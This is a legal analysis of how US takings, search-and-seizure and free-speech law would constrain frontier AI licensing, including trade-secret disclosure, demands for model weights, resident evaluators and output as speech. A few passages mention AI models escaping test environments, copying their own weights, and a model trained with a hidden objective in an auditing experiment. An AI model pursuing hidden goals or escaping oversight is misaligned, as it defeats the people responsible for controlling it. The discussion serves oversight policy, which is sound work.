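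Officials don't get unlimited access to a company's secrets just because its product is dangerous. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand, and let the state publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as a taking. Judge Juan Torruella thought the economic effect was "potentially tremendous", because the lists would make the brands much easier to copy. He also wrote that a state that wants to destroy valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". Cigarettes are deadly, but Massachusetts struggled to justify the law because the link between publishing the ingredients and saving lives was weak.

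Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, thinks courts have become too protective of corporate secrets. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, she argues that disclosure can be a condition of entering the market, and that American courts long accepted this, upholding laws that made sellers of food, fertilizer and other goods reveal what was in them. The Supreme Court quoted one of these cases, *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), in *Monsanto*. A syrup maker had objected to listing its ingredients on the label, and the Court held that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds secret was subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product. On this view, a company may keep a secret, but it has no right to sell the public a product while hiding what the public needs to know about it.

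The history is persuasive about labels and safety information. But a general rule that a state may demand disclosure as a condition of market entry has the same defect as Holmes's argument about the policeman, because the state could impose any condition it liked. *Horne* bars the government from taking raisins without compensation as a condition of letting growers sell them. Kapczynski's argument works best for information that describes the product and its risks, which is roughly what *Monsanto* allowed EPA to publish.

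### Is a model more like a pesticide or a raisin?

The government would compare a frontier model to a pesticide. Congress would have passed the licensing act because it found that these models could help people build weapons or escape human control, and the agency would ask for information about those dangers. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* called disclosure "a narrowly drawn condition on the right to market" dangerous chemicals. The same description would fit a duty to report how well a model answers questions about nerve agents.

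A developer would reply that most people use these models to write emails and fix code, and that selling software is as ordinary a business as selling raisins. If requiring a license were enough to turn a lawful activity into a government benefit, *Horne* would protect nobody, because Congress could require a license to sell any product, including raisins. Blackmun also relied on decades of pesticide regulation, and frontier AI has no comparable history. Finally, Monsanto received ten years' exclusive use of some of its data in return, and none of the AI bills offers developers that.

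The government should win when it demands safety information. Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by both the danger of the product and the connection between the danger and the data, and the results of a bioweapons test satisfy both. But the comparison weakens as the information demanded becomes less closely related to the hazard. Even the pesticide statute generally barred EPA from publishing manufacturing processes unless publication was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. A detailed training recipe is closer to a manufacturing process than to a safety test, and if the government demands the weights, it is demanding the product itself, as it did in the raisin program.

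### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, gives courts a chance to apply these cases to AI. The statute requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer processed them. The law covers models released since 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets.

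Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and the next day posted a short disclosure that, it says, reveals no secrets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law is a taking under either of two tests. Courts treat an order letting strangers onto private land as an automatic taking, and the motion argues that forced publication is similar because the right to exclude others is the whole point of a trade secret. Alternatively, it argues that xAI should win under *Penn Central* because the company began developing its data methods in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and because the main readers of a detailed summary would be its rivals. xAI also claimed that the law is too vague and compels speech.

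The automatic-taking argument conflicted with a recent precedent, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which binds federal courts in California. Oregon makes drug companies report details of large price increases, and officials may publish a trade secret from those reports if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that every such publication was a taking. The Ninth Circuit applied the *Penn Central* factors instead of an automatic rule because *Monsanto* had used them, the *Lucas* rule about total loss of value seemed to be limited to land, and publication would not destroy all of a secret's value in every case. PhRMA also lost under *Penn Central*. It had challenged the public-interest exception in all its possible uses, although Oregon had never published a claimed secret.

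On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal ruled that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On the takings claim, he accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had argued in generalities about the industry, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The speech claim came closest to succeeding, while the vagueness claim failed for now, partly because xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its complaint.

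A company that has to describe a secret to protect it can ask to file the evidence under seal, which judges regularly allow. xAI's motion cites a court order that protected AI training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A plaintiff with sealed evidence about a specific method could therefore get further than xAI did.

Bernal's ruling may be reversed on appeal. xAI called it "flawed from top to bottom" in its appeal brief (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). On 18 November the company asked the appeals court to reverse it, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

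The Supreme Court could also change the law through the Oregon case. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI filed a brief in March, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. A ruling for the drug companies would weaken the part of *Monsanto* that relied on the industry's long history of regulation.

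Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would expose anything valuable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs. A developer can state that it filters its data without revealing the filter. Hattingh thinks California's position is weakest on older models. The state can describe disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but a company that released a model in 2023 can't go back and decide not to.

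*Monsanto* partly supports California, because the Court found no taking of the pre-1972 data even though Monsanto had submitted them before Congress authorized disclosure. Ordinary trade-secret law protects xAI from thieves and disloyal employees, but it doesn't guarantee that regulators will never request information. However, Monsanto had given the government those data voluntarily, in an industry long used to regulation. xAI has a better claim for models it released before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024 than for anything it has released since.

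### From a confidential report to a copy of the weights

If Congress passed a licensing act that clearly listed what applicants must hand over, a developer that applied afterward would have full notice of the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. The developer's chance of winning a takings case would then depend mainly on who received the information and what they were allowed to do with it.

Requiring a developer to report confidentially to the agency carries almost no legal risk for the government. If officials read about a training method and tell nobody, the developer keeps both the method and its lead over competitors. Developers can report most of what an agency needs to judge a model this way, including test results, security plans and descriptions of the training data.

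A public summary is riskier, and the risk grows with the detail. A statement that a model's training data include scientific papers up to a certain date gives competitors very little. A list of every source, with the proportion of each in the final mixture, could save a competitor months of experiments. After *Philip Morris*, an agency that wants to publish such a list should be able to explain how publishing it would make the public safer. Hattingh notes that confidential disclosure to regulators might meet part of the public's need.

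Requiring a developer to share a secret with a rival is very different from requiring it to share with an auditor. An auditor bound to secrecy is little different from the agency, but a rival destroys the secret's value by using it, even if nobody else learns it. An AI agency might want to require sharing with rivals if one developer found an inexpensive way to stop its models from helping with weapons and the agency wanted every developer to adopt it. *Monsanto* suggests that Congress could require this if it announced the rule in advance, and that the sharing can be a public use even if it benefits competitors. The pesticide statute shows how to make such a rule fairer. It required competitors to offer payment and let either side take a dispute over the amount to binding arbitration.

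The government would face the most serious challenge if it required a copy of the weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without paying its developer. The developer would cite *Horne*, which treated the physical appropriation of goods as an automatic taking, and would argue that the government had seized its most valuable asset. The government would answer that the raisin growers in *Horne* lost their goods, while the developer still has its model and can sell access to it. No court has decided which argument is right.

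The outcome would probably depend heavily on how the government could use the copy and how long it could keep it. If officials could use the copy only for safety tests and had to delete it afterward, a court could treat the demand as a condition on submitting information, as in *Monsanto*. If agencies could use the model for their own work without paying, the demand would look much more like the raisin program. A developer that had already published its weights would have no secret to lose in either case.

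Every additional copy of the model weights also gives thieves another target, which conflicts with a safety agency's purpose. The government could reduce this risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers, or by having an independent custodian hold an encrypted copy that officials could open only in specified emergencies. Either arrangement would also weaken the takings claim, because the government could not use the weights freely.

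### Keeping the information secret

The Trade Secrets Act bans unauthorized disclosure through official agency decisions as well as leaks, but it has gaps that matter for AI. Congress can authorize disclosure in another statute, and Justice O'Connor doubted that the act covers an agency's internal use of trade secrets. The act also generally doesn't apply to private firms, such as the independent verification organizations that the AI bills would rely on. Congress closed a similar gap for pesticides in 1978 by making wrongful disclosure a crime for contractors as well as employees.

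State AI laws let developers redact the documents they publish. California's SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to withstand takings claims better than AB 2013, because both exempt trade secrets and concern catastrophic risks. Under the July FRONTIER bill, verification organizations would see unredacted materials, so a developer could hide a passage from its competitors but not from the organization judging its safety.

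Redaction clauses encourage companies to label too much information secret. PhRMA counted more than 10,500 trade secret claims in drug companies' Oregon reports by December 2023. The 1972 pesticide law had a sensible procedure for handling such claims. EPA could reject a company's secrecy claim, but the company could then ask a federal court to decide before EPA published the information. An AI statute could copy that procedure and require developers to justify each redaction to the agency.

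Congress should also be careful about promising secrecy. The government ran into trouble over Monsanto's data from the 1970s because Congress had guaranteed secrecy without foreseeing that it would want to publish the data. An AI statute could state the exceptions from the start, for example by allowing disclosure to other agencies or the public when necessary to prevent serious harm.

### Compensation

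If the federal government takes a trade secret, the developer usually can't get a court to stop it. The Fifth Amendment lets the government pay afterward, so in *Monsanto* the Court threw out an injunction against EPA and told the company to sue the United States for compensation under the Tucker Act. Remedies against states are less settled. xAI argues that a court should block AB 2013 because California has no way to pay for the secrets the law would destroy.

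Compensation depends on the owner's loss, which can be very different from the government's gain. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on a model and the agency demands a copy of the weights. If the copy is stored securely and nobody uses it, the developer may have lost nothing, so even a court that found a taking might award nothing. If officials deliberately published the weights under a statute that allowed it, the loss could exceed $1 billion, since the developer would lose future profits as well as the investment.

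Theft of model weights from a government server would be harder to remedy. Courts generally treat a loss caused by careless officials as a tort and not as a taking, and the law that allows tort suits against the United States has many exceptions. The developer could lose the whole value of its model and recover little or nothing, unless the licensing act made the government responsible for the loss.

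## Audits, resident inspectors and access to models

A developer's own report may leave out a bad test result, so an agency will sometimes want to run its own tests on the model, read the company's files or send an inspector to the building. Two constitutional provisions limit this access. The Takings Clause protects a company's right to keep outsiders off its property. The Fourth Amendment protects it from unreasonable searches, and in most industries an inspector needs a warrant if the company refuses. An inspection that takes no property can still be an unreasonable search, so the agency has to comply with both provisions.

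### The right to keep people out

A California regulation let union organizers visit farms to recruit workers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al* (2021). Cedar Point, a strawberry grower, complained that organizers had arrived at five in the morning, some with bullhorns. It sued with another grower, and they won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021).

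Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that California had given other people a right to enter the growers' land, rather than only restricting how the growers used it. The majority held that this was an automatic taking, so the *Penn Central* factors did not apply, even though the access was part-time. CalChamber Alert's *Law Giving Unions Access to Private Property Ruled Unconstitutional* (2021) explains the Court's reasoning that a right to enter on 364 days of the year can be a taking just as a right to enter on all 365 can.

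A law ordering AI companies to admit evaluators for three hours a day would look much like the access rule that the Supreme Court held to be a taking in *Cedar Point*. But Chief Justice Roberts recognized three exceptions, which OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* sets out. An isolated trespass is a tort, not a taking. Longstanding limits on property rights also remain in force, so the police don't take property by entering with a valid warrant. Finally, the government may make access a condition of a benefit such as a license, if the condition meets the tests of essential nexus and rough proportionality.

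The exception that matters for AI covers licenses. Roberts wrote that when a license depends on access for "reasonable health and safety inspections", the nexus and proportionality requirements "should not be difficult to satisfy". His examples were federal inspections of pesticides, hydropower projects, drugs and nuclear materials.

The passage was an aside, because the growers' case involved no license. It is still the closest the Court has come to applying the exaction test outside building permits. An AI agency should be able to pass that test, because the dangers that would justify refusing a license are the same ones an evaluator looks for. Proportionality would mostly limit how much the evaluator may see. The agency could easily defend access to safety test results, but not to salary records.

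Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the California rule "regulates (but does not appropriate)" the right to exclude, as quoted by Courthouse News. He also doubted that the exception for inspections was secure, and listed inspection laws that the majority's new rule might endanger, from food safety to preschool licensing. The Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog points out that the majority said only that such inspections will "generally" not be takings. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) agrees with Breyer that many common programs may be at risk.

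The boundary is unclear. *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* argues that the organizers' visits should have fallen within the exception, because they helped end violence in the fields and led to contracts that protected workers from pesticides. If that safety purpose was not enough, an AI agency can't assume that its visits will qualify just because it calls them safety inspections.

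Breyer's concern is much weaker for an inspection that a licensing statute expressly requires. Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access* reports that Roberts answered it by pointing out that the government may demand inspections in return for permits and licenses. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the growers, called admitting government inspectors "frequently a reasonable condition of a government-issued license" in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief*. A developer would do better to rely on *Horne*, which Roberts cited, and argue that permission to train a model, like permission to sell raisins, is not a special benefit.

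### When an inspector needs a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal workplace inspector needed a warrant to enter the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, even though the statute allowed inspections of almost any workplace without one. When the inspector arrived in 1975, the owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, so Barlow refused to let the inspector in without a warrant.

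Under the ruling, an agency can still get a warrant without evidence that a particular business has broken the law. A judge can issue one if the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, based for example on accident rates in the industry, and can do so without telling the owner in advance. An agency regulating AI could use this procedure for occasional surprise visits, but it would be clumsy for an evaluator who works at the company every day.

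The Court left an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that officials will be watching. *New York v. Burger* (1987) set the present test for them. Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his list of vehicles. He had neither, and they found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and allowed warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business under three conditions:

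- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The inspections have to be warrantless to work, for example because a delay would let owners hide stolen parts.
- The statute does the job of a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

Lower courts then applied the exception to more and more businesses, until *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by 5 votes to 4.

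Justice Sotomayor wrote that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses. So a license requirement alone does not make an industry closely regulated. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that hotels were closely regulated.

*Patel* requires that businesses in other industries have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker's review of a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as covering most government inspection programs. The requirement is easy to meet. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues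 itself and the business can challenge, is enough. No review is needed if the business complies voluntarily, and an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may seize the records while the challenge is pending.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

A developer would point out that officials have never searched AI companies without warrants, and that the Supreme Court has not added an industry to its list of those subject to warrantless inspections since 1987. The agency's best reply comes from the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). The Court wrote that an industry's regulatory history cannot be the only criterion, because a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could then never be inspected without a warrant.

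Courts disagree about how much weight to give an industry's danger. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit joined two other federal appeals courts in treating danger as one factor among several, while a fourth court seems to treat it as a requirement. A licensing act based on findings of catastrophic risk should satisfy either approach. The Fifth Circuit also considers whether the industry has a history of warrantless searches, how extensive the regulation is, and whether states regulate the industry in similar ways. Frontier AI has no history of warrantless searches, and the state laws in force mainly require disclosure.

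The same court insisted on defining the industry narrowly, asking whether charter fishing, rather than fishing in general, was closely regulated. This approach could help an AI agency. Software as a whole can't plausibly be called closely regulated, but the label would be more plausible for a handful of companies training the most powerful models under a detailed federal statute.

Even so, the first judge to consider this might well refuse to let a single new statute create its own exception to the warrant rule. Congress would be safer treating AI as an ordinary industry and giving developers the review that *Patel* requires.

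Congress also can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by sending private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required some and strongly encouraged others. A federally licensed verification organization that inspects a developer under a federal statute would probably count as the government's agent too. The access clause in the July FRONTIER bill would have the same defect as the Los Angeles hotel rule if a developer faced penalties for refusing a verification organization's request and had no chance to contest it first.

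### Trackers on fishing boats

The charter boat case is the closest precedent for continuous monitoring as a license condition. Charter captains in the Gulf of Mexico need a federal permit to take customers fishing. In 2020 the Commerce Department required them to install a device that transmitted the boat's location at least once an hour, every day of the year, even when the owner used it privately. The trial court upheld the rule in an opinion that Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, called "quite sound". The Fifth Circuit reversed and set the rule aside.

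The court formally ruled for the captains under the fisheries statute and the APA. The government relied partly on a clause allowing conditions that are "necessary and appropriate" for conserving fish, and the court held that a condition's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs. Each device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, for businesses that earned about $26,000 a year. The captains already had to report every trip and every fish. When the judges asked for one example of an inaccurate report, the government's lawyer could not give one. The agency had also failed to answer public comments that raised the Fourth Amendment.

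Two of the three judges concluded that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but the court did not decide the point. In 2024 a federal judge in Maine dismissed a challenge by lobster fishers to a similar state rule requiring trackers on their boats, reasoning that lobster fishing is closely regulated and that the rule met the *Burger* test.

An AI agency might want a live feed of how a developer uses its most capable models internally. Cost would rarely be a problem, since even an expensive system would take a far smaller share of a frontier developer's budget than the tracker took of a captain's income. The agency would also be better able to justify the need for monitoring than the government was when it lost the Gulf case. Unlike a captain, who knows where the boat went, a developer may not know what its model has been doing, and it can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.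 The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE bill partly by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Privacy is the harder problem, because a feed of everything the model does would include employees' conversations with it, and customers' conversations if the model has been released. In January 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on all their local hosts every month. The judge thought the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment because it demanded so much data, so often, without any individual reason or prior review. The city later settled for a narrower version. An AI agency could reduce this risk by having automated monitors search the feed for defined warning signs, such as a model copying its own weights, and send officials only the matches.

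### How much access an audit needs

Outside evaluators mostly depend on what developers choose to give them. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organization, notes that several companies voluntarily give outsiders access before release. It adds that testing has become harder because AI agents choose their own strategies for reaching a goal and don't always behave the same way twice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

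A 2025 experiment gives some direct evidence on the value of deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One failed team doesn't prove much, but the result fits the common-sense view that it is hard to discover a model's hidden goal by questioning it.

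Developers have sometimes given evaluators much more than the ability to query a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, another evaluation organization, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. But a company can stop cooperating at any time. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, describes the best independent evaluators as surviving "on whatever access they can negotiate". Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

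US law allows the government to require most of the access that evaluators want.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can learn | Safest legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | How it responds to chosen tests | License condition |
| Internal documents and training logs | What the developer tested, and what it found but did not publish | License condition or subpoena, with a chance to object first |
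| Weights, studied on the developer's computers | How the model reaches its answers, and abilities it may be hiding | License condition that limits the use to safety testing |
| Continuous monitoring | What the model does between tests | Express statutory power, with limits on what officials see |
| Evaluators in the building | How staff actually handle risks | Express statutory power, with rules on scope and a way to settle disputes |

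Querying a model raises few legal problems. If the model is already on sale, an official who opens an account and asks it questions isn't conducting a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a plainclothes detective who went into a shop and bought magazines had not searched the shop. An unreleased model is different because the public has no access to it, but testing it is the most natural condition to attach to a license for release.

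**Documents and logs** are ordinary business records. An agency can usually subpoena them if they are relevant to its work and the request isn't too broad or vague. A request for all tests of a named model for bioweapons assistance would meet this standard, but a request for "all communications about safety" at a company with thousands of employees would probably be too broad.

If evaluators study weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy, this raises much the same search question as inspecting other records. The Energy Department testing bill that Congress considered would have let officials ask for a system's underlying code, training data, weights and architecture, according to FedScoop. The agency would still need to explain why querying the model was not enough. The hidden-goal experiment would support that explanation, though a court would want more than one such result.

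### Evaluators with a desk at the company

The SAFE draft would go further and station government evaluators inside AI companies. By September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had themselves called for embedding third-party evaluators, according to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

More than 100 people signed that open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access to a company's systems, data, tools and physical spaces as its own "highly privileged employees", and to be able to speak to staff one on one. They would make exceptions for customers' sensitive data, and let companies redact published findings for a limited time to protect trade secrets and security. Several signers run evaluation organizations,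 which would gain work and influence from the arrangement, so a court might give their view of what is necessary less weight than experimental evidence.

A nuclear regulation already gives government inspectors very similar access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each operating site. Plant owners must give them rent-free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identification and safety checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission rotates inspectors between sites so that they don't become too close to the people they watch.

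A bill from Representative Mike Levin would extend the program by keeping a full-time inspector at each closed plant until workers have moved all the used fuel from cooling pools into dry storage (congress.wiki, *INSPECT Act of 2025*, 2025). It has not advanced since Levin introduced it in July 2025.

The nuclear comparison supports the SAFE draft on takings, because Roberts cited the nuclear inspection statute as an example of access that the government may attach to a license. It helps less on searches, because nuclear plants have operated under detailed federal licenses from the beginning and their operators expect inspectors. The work also differs, because a resident inspector at a reactor mostly watches equipment, attends meetings and reads records, while an AI evaluator has to run experiments on the product itself. Those experiments use computing power that the developer could otherwise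 sell or spend on research, so the statute should either limit the amount used or provide compensation for it.

An evaluator would also see secrets far more valuable than those a reactor inspector sees. A duty of secrecy would prevent their publication, but it would not stop an evaluator who remembers them from later working for a competitor. Congress could require a waiting period before an evaluator takes such a job.

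Congress should explicitly authorize the agency to station evaluators, as the SAFE draft does. After the charter boat case, it would be risky for an agency to rely on a general clause about necessary conditions. The statute should also limit the evaluators to work that bears on catastrophic risk. A rule that let them go anywhere and read anything would fail *Burger*'s requirement of a defined scope, even if a court accepted that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry.

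States may address this question before Congress does. In *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, Mendelsohn (2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and on 3 December the two chambers were still negotiating. The bill will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January 2027.

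Disputes are inevitable when an evaluator works in the building every day. Suppose an evaluator asks for a researcher's private notes on a failed experiment, and the company's lawyers refuse because the notes describe an unreleased product. Under *Patel*, the agency should not be able to fine the company until a neutral decision-maker has reviewed the refusal. The company could preserve the notes while an administrative judge decided within a day or two. If the evaluator had reason to believe that a model was escaping, the agency would not have to wait, because the Fourth Amendment has long allowed officials to act without a warrant in an emergency.

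## Free speech limits on approving models and requiring disclosures

Officials use an evaluator's findings to help decide whether the public may use a model. If releasing a model is speech, the First Amendment limits how they make that decision. The First Amendment also limits what an agency can force a developer to publish. The Supreme Court has never decided whether any part of a language model is speech, and the answer may differ for training a model, publishing its weights, selling access to it, and the text it produces.

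### Code, training runs and weights

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when export rules treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed an export license to publish it. He won 2–1 in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as mathematicians do in equations. The government objected that code also controls a computer. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this would not entitle the government to require a license to speak.

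Her opinion was precedent for less than five months. On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never decided the question. A similar ruling from the federal appeals court in Cincinnati still stands. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, the court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

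A developer that publishes its training code therefore has a good claim to be speaking. That claim is harder to make for weights, because a file of a trillion numbers means nothing to someone reading it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms but not weights, which instruct a machine and are not discussed number by number. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Fletcher's opinion for the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher write that the court refused to protect it. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, although it upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs.

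Researchers study weights to learn how models work, so a university lab that published them with a paper would have a stronger free speech claim than a company that released them to win customers. *Junger*'s second point would probably still apply to the lab, because anyone who downloads the file can run the model.

Training has the weakest free speech claim of the four, because a training run communicates nothing to anyone while it is under way. A developer could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, and argue that computing power is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper. But that tax applied only to the press, and mostly to a few large papers, whereas a license for training runs above a computing threshold would cover models that control robots as well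 as models that write essays.

### Selling access and the text a model produces

A company that sells access to a model would rather base its free speech claim on the text the model generates, which looks most like speech. But that text has no obvious speaker, because the developer doesn't know what the model will write, the user didn't write it, and a machine has no constitutional rights.

The Supreme Court addressed a related problem in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but the majority treated a company's choices about what to show in its main feed as protected expression. Justice Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she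 reasoned, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove whatever is hateful, because it isn't clear that any person has then chosen to exclude a particular view.

Barrett left the question open, and lower courts have started to rely on that. According to JOLT Digest, Illinois defeated TikTok's speech defense early in a lawsuit after alleging that the company's algorithm optimizes only for users' attention, regardless of subject matter. Law professor Goldman (2024) expected the *Moody* litigation itself to take years to produce a final answer.

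*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had compared its product to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

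Critics of the ruling think it is obvious that words are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls Conway's line curious and contrary to law and logic. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the words "at this stage" and suspects that the company's lawyers took them as an invitation to try again with more evidence. The ruling does not bind other judges, and the lawyers never tried again because the parties settled in January 2026.

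Mark and Scher propose a sensible middle position. Courts will probably protect what people write with a model, as they protect what people write with any other tool, without giving the model rights of its own. I would add that most of the protection may come from listeners' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. A reader's interest in a chatbot's answer doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote it.

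### The case for treating release as conduct

Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented in *Bernstein*, thought the majority had treated encryption code as a message when it was really a tool. He conceded that academics sometimes discuss the code, but said nearly everyone who obtains it wants to keep messages secret and has no interest in reading it. Because the export rules also covered encryption hardware but not printed articles, he inferred that officials cared about what the code did. On this view, a professor could still challenge a particular refusal but could not have the whole licensing system struck down.

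The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that books flights or breaks into networks. A license to release such a model regulates what the model does, and the words it produces in the process are often instructions to other software. The reasoning applies less well to a chatbot, because people who ask a chatbot about history want the words themselves.

TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that filed a brief in *Garcia*, would extend the conduct view to all output. It argues that text generated by statistical methods lacks human intent and so isn't speech. Salib (2024) agrees that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot answers. But Salib also concedes, as other defenders of AI regulation tend not to, that effective safety laws must restrict the content of model outputs. So if outputs count as speech, the government can't easily claim that those laws are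 content-neutral.

A court that fully accepted the conduct view would not apply the First Amendment. More likely, it would find that some speech is involved and apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden much more speech than necessary. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld under that standard the law forcing TikTok's sale, even though the law threatened to close a service with 170 million American users. The Court accepted Congress's concern about Chinese access to users' data without requiring proof that China had already misused it.

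### Approval before release

If releasing a model is speech, requiring permission first is a prior restraint. Courts are most hostile to orders that stop a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government couldn't stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin made a rare exception and barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another paper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

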